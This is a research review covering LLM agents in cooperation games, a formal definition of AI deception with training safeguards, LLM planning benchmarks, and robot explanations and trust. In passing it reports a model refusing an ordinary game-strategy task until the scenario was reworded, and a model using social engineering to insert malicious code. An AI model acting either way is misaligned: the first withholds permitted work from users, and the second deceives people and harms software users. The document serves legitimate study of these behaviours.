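In June 2025 Willis was due to start on a project about the cooperative behaviour of AI agents, led by Yali Du at King's and funded by the UK AI Security Institute. STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that is booking a doctor's appointment and must choose between taking the earliest slot and leaving it for someone who may be more ill. The project was meant to produce a set of tests that developers could use on their own models. According to King's College London's *King's scientists receive government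 funding to enable smooth transition* (2025), the institute offered up to £400,000 for this project and another on the skills of maritime operators.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, counts here as follow-on work because it credits a different grant from the centre's and Willis was no longer a student at the centre. It tests three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote "collective" and "selfish" strategies for three games. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares the proceeds. In the collective risk game, the group gets a benefit only if at least half contribute. In the common resource game, heavy use destroys the resource.

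The researchers simulated 512 users who could see how well another user was doing and copy that user's choice of model and attitude. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on the size of the agents' groups. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total reward to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
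|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish strategies came to dominate the large groups, whereas aggressive strategies had usually lost in the 2025 study. Differences between the games probably explain much of this. In a two-player match, a strategy can punish a defector by defecting in the next round. In the 2026 games, an agent sees only how many others cooperated, so it cannot punish a particular defector. Group size also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Applying Willis's earlier measure to this public goods game gives a threshold of 2/*n*, so agents would have to share half their rewards in groups of 4 but about 97% in groups of 64.

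Gemini's strategies did best of any model's in the public goods game, even when they were all selfish. But in the common resource game, groups of 64 using only its collective strategies reached just 50% welfare. A developer who tested Gemini only in groups of four would have missed this, because it did well at that size with any mix of strategies.

### How far the games carry over

In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues used small, cheap versions of all three models and limited the models' reasoning to save money. The agents could not talk, build reputations or revise their strategies during a game. The researchers present the results as signs of risk rather than predictions, and suggest that large deployments will need reputation systems or channels for communication.

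Such games may also reveal little about language models. The essay *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* points out that models' behaviour depends on a problem's wording, that their training data probably includes the classic games, and that they may behave differently if they recognise a test. It recommends measuring specific properties, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that put it at a disadvantage, across many different tasks.

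Willis's 2025 study contains evidence for this criticism. One prompt style disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. When the story was about academics who could share or hide their findings, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the academics to commercial engineers and kept the payoffs the same. The models also kept producing textbook game theory despite the disguise. Willis and colleagues take this as a sign that deployed agents would reason the same way, but the models may simply have recognised a familiar exercise.

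Most current systems avoid the dilemma because they have a single owner, who can tell all the agents to pursue the same goal. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* notes that one organisation usually runs the whole team of agents, and that systems mixing agents from different owners are only beginning to appear.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, question whether many of these teams are multi-agent systems in the established sense. Gabriele La Malfa of King's is one of the two lead authors, and the co-authors include Black, the centre's current director, and Luck, its founding director. The researchers argue that developers train language models to answer users, not to deal with other agents, and then script the cooperation through prompts or a central controller. Some of these systems do little more than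 take a majority vote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a team may outperform a single query to one model without having any collective intelligence, so a fair comparison would give both the same computing budget.

Part of the criticism concerns engineering problems that older research has addressed. If one agent sends data before another has finished with the last batch, the second needs a queue or a way to ask the first to wait. Many language-model systems avoid the issue by making agents take turns, which would not work for robots in a busy hospital. Agents in these systems also usually communicate in ordinary language, which is slow and ambiguous, although researchers developed structured languages for agents in the 1990s. Dylan Cope, another of the centre's students, worked on emergent communication, in which agents develop their own signals while learning to do a task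 together.

La Malfa and colleagues also object that researchers often describe complex group behaviour without measuring it. Willis's studies do better, since they report numerical measures of welfare and use environments that any program could enter. But their language models never interact, because each writes a strategy in advance and ordinary code plays the game. The results therefore show how well models plan for other agents, not how they would respond to them.

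### When does an agent deceive?

Francis Rhys Ward, at Imperial, worked on a definition of deception precise enough for a computer to check. The definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and agents' decisions affect one another and the agents' rewards. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) sets out the definition and illustrates it with a war game.

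In this game, a signaller is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats. A target sees that decision and chooses whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

The signaller does best by always defending. A weak signaller gets 2 if it bluffs by defending but only 1 if it retreats, since the target then attacks. The target does best by attacking only when it sees a retreat, because nine out of ten defenders are strong.

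The signaller deceives the target about a statement, here "the signaller is strong", if three conditions hold:

| Condition | How a weak signaller's bluff meets it |
|---|---|
| The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision. | If the target were never going to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of 2. Preventing the attack is therefore its reason for defending. |
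| The target believes the statement, and it is false. | The target acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. |
| The signaller does not believe the statement. | The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not show a belief that it is strong. |

Some ways of misleading people do not meet the conditions for deception. A hospital robot with a faulty sensor may wrongly tell a nurse that the lift is free, but this is a mistake rather than deception if the robot acts on the same information. If a robot parks by the lift to recharge and a nurse concludes that the lift is broken, the robot has not deceived the nurse, because it would have parked there whatever the nurse concluded.

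The last condition does not require the signaller to know the truth. On a strict reading of the test for belief, the weak signaller does not believe it is weak either, since it would act the same way if it were strong. The condition on intention is therefore the main way to tell a bluff from an accident.

### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception in both the war game and a game about reporting a number. In the second game, the target bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Without safeguards, the signaller learned to deceive in both games.

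One safeguard removes the link between the signaller's action and the target's decision during training, so the signaller cannot learn to influence the target. This produced honest behaviour in the war game. In the number game, it left the signaller with nothing to learn, because influencing the target was its only way to earn a reward. The other safeguard, shielding, rejects any new policy that meets the definition of deception in any possible situation. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games.

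These 2023 experiments are small proofs of concept. Each game has one step, the target never adapts, and there are so few situations that the program can check them all. Shielding also must start from a policy known to be honest.

### Can an AI system believe or intend anything?

Because Ward's definitions refer only to behaviour, one could object that they apply too widely. A thermostat acts as though the room is cold and would act differently if it were warm, but few people would say it has beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues limit the definitions to systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. This excludes an ordinary thermostat but still includes very simple learning programs, such as the signaller in the war game.

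The essay on the prisoner's dilemma argues that current language models are not very strategic, so a model that defects may not meaningfully intend to. That argument has become harder to defend as models have improved. ITPro's *Anthropic's Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack* describes UK government tests in which an agent used social engineering while trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

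Even for a capable model, the tests for belief and intention are difficult to carry out because they depend on what the agent would do if it had seen something else or if an outcome were guaranteed. In the war game, researchers can change one variable and calculate the answer. With a language model, they would usually have to change the prompt, and the new wording could alter the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. La Malfa and colleagues also point out that language models can give different answers to the same input and often confuse what they know with what other agents know. Researchers would need to repeat a test many times with varied wording to learn much about what such a model believes.

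## Planning, explanation and human trust

A symbolic planner doesn't need such tests, because anyone can read the facts it starts from. For the insulin delivery, it starts from the facts that the robot and the insulin are at the pharmacy and that the lift works. The goal is for Ward 4 to have insulin.

At the start, the robot can only load the insulin or drive to the lift. If the planner tries driving first, the robot can ride up to the ward but gets stuck there, because it has no insulin to hand over and the model has no action for going back. The planner drops that branch and tries loading first, which leads to the lift, the ward and the goal. This model has only seven reachable states, so the planner could list them all. In larger problems, planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the most promising branches first.

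### Answering "why not?"

Suppose the hospital also has a ramp, and a nurse asks why the robot took the lift instead. The planner can add using the ramp to the problem as a requirement, plan again and compare the results.

| Step | Robot's plan | Plan using the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load (1 minute) | Load (1 minute) |
| 2 | Drive to lift (2 minutes) | Drive to ramp (3 minutes) |
| 3 | Ride up (1 minute) | Climb ramp (6 minutes) |
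| 4 | Hand over (1 minute) | Hand over (1 minute) |
| Total | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The answer is that the ramp would take six minutes longer. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't leave the loading until last, there is no valid second plan to compare, so the answer is the precondition that fails. Many planners stop at the first valid plan they find, so the nurse's plan will occasionally be better, and a "why not?" question can expose a poor decision.

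*Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes such answers from plan explanation, which helps people understand a plan by putting it into ordinary language or showing how its steps depend on each other. Another technique, model reconciliation, is used when the person and the planner have different models. For example, if the nurse thinks the lift is still out of order, the planner needs to explain that an engineer repaired it this morning, because journey times would not correct the mistake. King's also had a separately funded project on explaining plans, Trust in Human-Machine Partnerships, whose results do not count as the centre's.

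Most experiments on robot explanations take place in controlled settings, often with explanations the researchers chose by hand. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà instead generated explanations in real time and tried them outside the laboratory. Their method uses counterfactuals, which describe what the robot would have done in other circumstances.

### Can a language model do the planning?

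All these answers depend on the model, and people who write models tend to leave out what they find obvious, for example that insulin spoils if it gets too warm. Ma'ayan Armony's project at the centre is about this kind of common-sense knowledge for robot plans.

In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) prompted a language model for the preconditions and intermediate goals that everyday instructions leave out, then passed its suggestions to a symbolic planner. In simulation, the planner produced more valid plans and completed more tasks with these suggestions than without them.

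In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, supported by the centre's grant, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) had the language model write the whole plan. They gave 14 models problems from Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and Logistics, which involves delivering packages. Some prompts were in English and others in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. A symbolic planner supplied the shortest correct plan for each problem.

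Most such studies count only the plans that reach the goal. Armony and colleagues also measured how many of a plan's actions could be carried out before one broke the rules, and how many edits would turn a failed plan into the correct one. In one example, a model's eight-action plan failed immediately because it began by lifting block *a* off block *c*, when *a* was not on *c*. But swapping the names *a* and *b* throughout and deleting two later actions turns it into the shortest correct plan.

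Only 21.9% of the language models' plans were valid. On average, only the first 2.65 actions were possible, while the symbolic planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions. Repairs such as swapping names raised the share of valid plans to 27.5%, but they use the correct plan as a guide, so they are a way to study failures and not a planning method. Success also varied widely between models, ranging in Blocksworld from 1% for a small Llama model to 94% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

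A 2026 revision of the study tested eight newer models on five sets of problems. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 54% of its plans valid overall, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. In the table, Blocksworld 3 is a version of Blocksworld with shorter solutions.

| Problem set | PDDL, one example | English, tracking each state | English, one example | English, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
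| Blocksworld 3 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Elevator | 65% | 89% | 87% | 6% |
| Satellite | 81% | 27% | 33% | 0% |
| Logistics | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that solves 90% of the Blocksworld problems with two of the prompts can evidently plan with blocks, so its scores of zero with other prompts may come from how those prompts describe the problem or how the software converts the answers into formal plans. Only 34% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's Blocksworld 3 plans reached the goal, although nearly every action in them was correct. Many of these plans seem to have stopped too early.

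The same model did far better in a test by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 new problems in PDDL, some with hundreds of blocks, and used a separate program to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best symbolic planner, a recent competition winner, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-3.5 solved none. After all the meaningful names were replaced with random strings, Gemini still solved 231.

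The general claim that language models cannot plan is therefore no longer true of newer models, though their abilities are still uneven. Gemini solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, of which the competition winner solved 31. The newer models also use far more computing power than symbolic planners, which often need only seconds on one processor core.

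A hospital could combine the two by letting a language model propose plans and a symbolic checker reject any that break a rule. Every accepted plan would then be valid in the planning model. But the checker could not show that a task is impossible, and sometimes that is what a nurse needs to know. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that open language models of up to 27 billion parameters are weak at recognising impossible tasks. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were better at judging whether a single action is possible, but hardly any better at judging which situations a series of actions could ever reach.

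### Putting a learned plan into words

Some robots plan with a model that they have learned from experience. Dreamer, a system that plans this way, predicts the results of its actions but stores each predicted situation as numbers that people cannot read. At King's, Barker and Leonetti added a translator to Dreamer in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (2026). Their system, Somniloquy, describes a plan in English before the robot acts.

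During the translator's training, a hand-written program called the narrator reads the true state of the simulated world and describes what happened. The translator learns to produce the same description from Dreamer's numbers alone. Barker and Leonetti then tested it by translating a 16-step plan, carrying out the plan and comparing the translation with the narrator's account of the result.

Translations scored consistently high in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and fairly high but less consistently in a simulated kitchen. A third test used a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to random places. The researchers translated 30 plans from each starting point, and the translations predicted the destinations in only roughly the proportions that occurred.

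The researchers used BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 that counts matching words and runs of up to four words. It is a poor guide to safety because it treats all words alike. In an otherwise matching 48-word description, one wrong word in the middle lowers the score only to about 0.95, even if that word is the dose of a medicine.

The score also depends on how accurate Dreamer's predictions are, not just on how faithfully they are translated. If Dreamer wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, a faithful translation will report that prediction and score lower when the cup falls. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their test cannot separate translation errors from errors in the learned model. Either kind of error would mislead a nurse who reads the description, but an engineer would need to know which part to fix. The study measured only accuracy and involved no users.

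### When people want an explanation

Lennart Wachowiak, a student at the centre, studied when a robot should explain itself. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak and colleagues showed 186 participants 16 videos of seven types of situation, including successful interactions, robot errors and tasks the robot could not do. After each video, participants said whether and how they wanted the robot to respond. The options included explaining why it had acted as it did, apologising and asking for help.

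Explaining why was always one of the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot was acting normally and successfully. Apologies and requests for help were useful in far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant links between these preferences and personal factors, such as a participant's general attitude to robots.

The study measured preferences, so it shows when people would welcome an explanation but not whether they would understand it or act on it sensibly. Participants were also watching someone else's robot. In later work, Wachowiak tried to detect when people needed an explanation during an interaction by tracking their eye movements as they cooked with an agent in a virtual kitchen.

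Surprise is another possible signal that an explanation is needed. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study from outside the centre, found that people wanted explanations more when a kitchen robot's action surprised them. They preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. A hospital robot, for example, might say, "I'm using the ramp to get insulin to Ward 4 because the lift is broken." The researchers wrote algorithms that identify surprising actions and build such explanations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

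Both findings leave out mistakes that people don't notice. A robot carrying insulin to the wrong ward looks normal until it arrives, so nobody would be surprised or want an explanation before then. If it explained itself only when people were surprised or wanted an explanation, it would stay silent when a warning would be most useful.

### Different people, different explanations

Hana Kopecka's project at the centre examined whether the best explanation depends on who receives it. In 2024, Kopecka, Jose Such and Michael Luck published a study of how preferences for AI explanations relate to cognitive style (a person's habitual way of thinking) and to social and cultural factors. A related paper, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, examined people's cognitive tendencies, how rational and autonomous they thought a robot was, and how far they accepted it. These factors affected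 which explanations people found useful, although hybrid explanations, which combine different types, performed best.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wachowiak's result, because people may agree that a robot should explain an error but disagree about what makes a good explanation. Kopecka's studies measured preferences and perceived usefulness, and an explanation can seem useful without improving anyone's decisions.

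Earlier research suggests how large the differences might be. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) cites evidence that people who think things through look for explanations more actively than people who rely on intuition. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) lists cultural differences; in one study it cites, Koreans wanted more context than Americans when explaining behaviour. It also notes that some cultures lack close equivalents of "belief" and "desire", which is awkward for BDI agents, whose explanations use those concepts.

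Giving people the explanation they expect can also mean telling them something false. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports explanations that people thought would fit a robot's actions. One participant, responding to a very human-like robot, wrote that the robot was "fed up of being inside". A robot could easily say that, but the user would learn nothing true about why it went out.

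### What farm workers want from robots

Muhammad Malik, another student at the centre, studied the views of UK fruit pickers on robots that might change their jobs. In *Harvesting Perspectives*, Malik, Brandão and Coopamootoo (2025) interviewed the workers about privacy, safety and inclusivity and grouped their answers into themes. The interviews measured attitudes and needs, not trust in a particular machine.

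According to STAI CDT's *Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (2025), workers described unsafe conditions, discrimination and harassment. They worried that robots would bring more surveillance and weaken the companionship that helps them through the work. But they also thought robots could lift heavy loads, spot hazards and help in emergencies, and some hoped robots could make managers treat people more fairly.

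The last hope is hard to reconcile with the worry about surveillance, because a robot that records how a manager treats workers will probably record the workers too. Who controls the recordings matters more here than how well the robot explains itself. A separate survey, *Investigating robot acceptance in UK agriculture*, found that agricultural workers preferred robots that assist with tasks and were especially averse to robots that make operational decisions.

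### Confidence and correct reliance

Under the centre's current definition of "trustworthy", an explanation fails if it gives users more confidence in a robot than is warranted. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots at Meet Users’ Need for Explanation*, point out that users who cannot follow a robot's decisions may suspect it of making errors or refusing to cooperate, and so accept it less. But that suspicion is sometimes correct, and an explanation that removes it in those cases does harm.

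*Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, examines how people react when a person or robot makes an offer that seems too generous, such as a cookie with two dollars. People imagine hidden risks or bad intentions, but a plausible explanation makes them less suspicious. Because the effect depends on plausibility, an explanation could reduce suspicion just as much when a robot's offer does carry a hidden risk.

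An experiment can detect this problem only if it includes cases where the robot is wrong. Suppose a nurse must accept or overrule 100 decisions by the delivery robot, 80 of which are correct. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Right decisions accepted (of 80) | Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Nurse judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 8 | 72 | 76 |
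| Always sounds convincing | 72 | 19 | 91 | 73 |
| Helps to reveal errors | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

The convincing explanation scores highest if the researchers count how often the nurse accepts the robot's decisions, and it would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire too. Yet the nurse makes slightly worse judgements with it than with no explanation. Only the last column measures correct reliance: accepting the robot's right decisions and overruling its wrong ones.

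None of these students' studies measured whether people rely on a robot correctly. Armony's and Barker's tests of plans and descriptions still help to answer the objection, because studying correct reliance requires knowing how often the robot and its explanations are wrong. Wachowiak's results suggest starting with visible errors, since people already want explanations after them.

Comparing plans may be a promising way to reveal errors, because it exposes the assumptions behind a decision. If the robot explains that the lift is six minutes faster than the ramp, a nurse who has just seen an engineer switch the lift off can overrule it. Researchers could test this by giving the planner a false fact in some trials and counting how often nurses notice. They should also check that explanations do not reduce justified distrust, such as a worker's wariness of a fruit-picking robot that reports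 its recordings to the manager.
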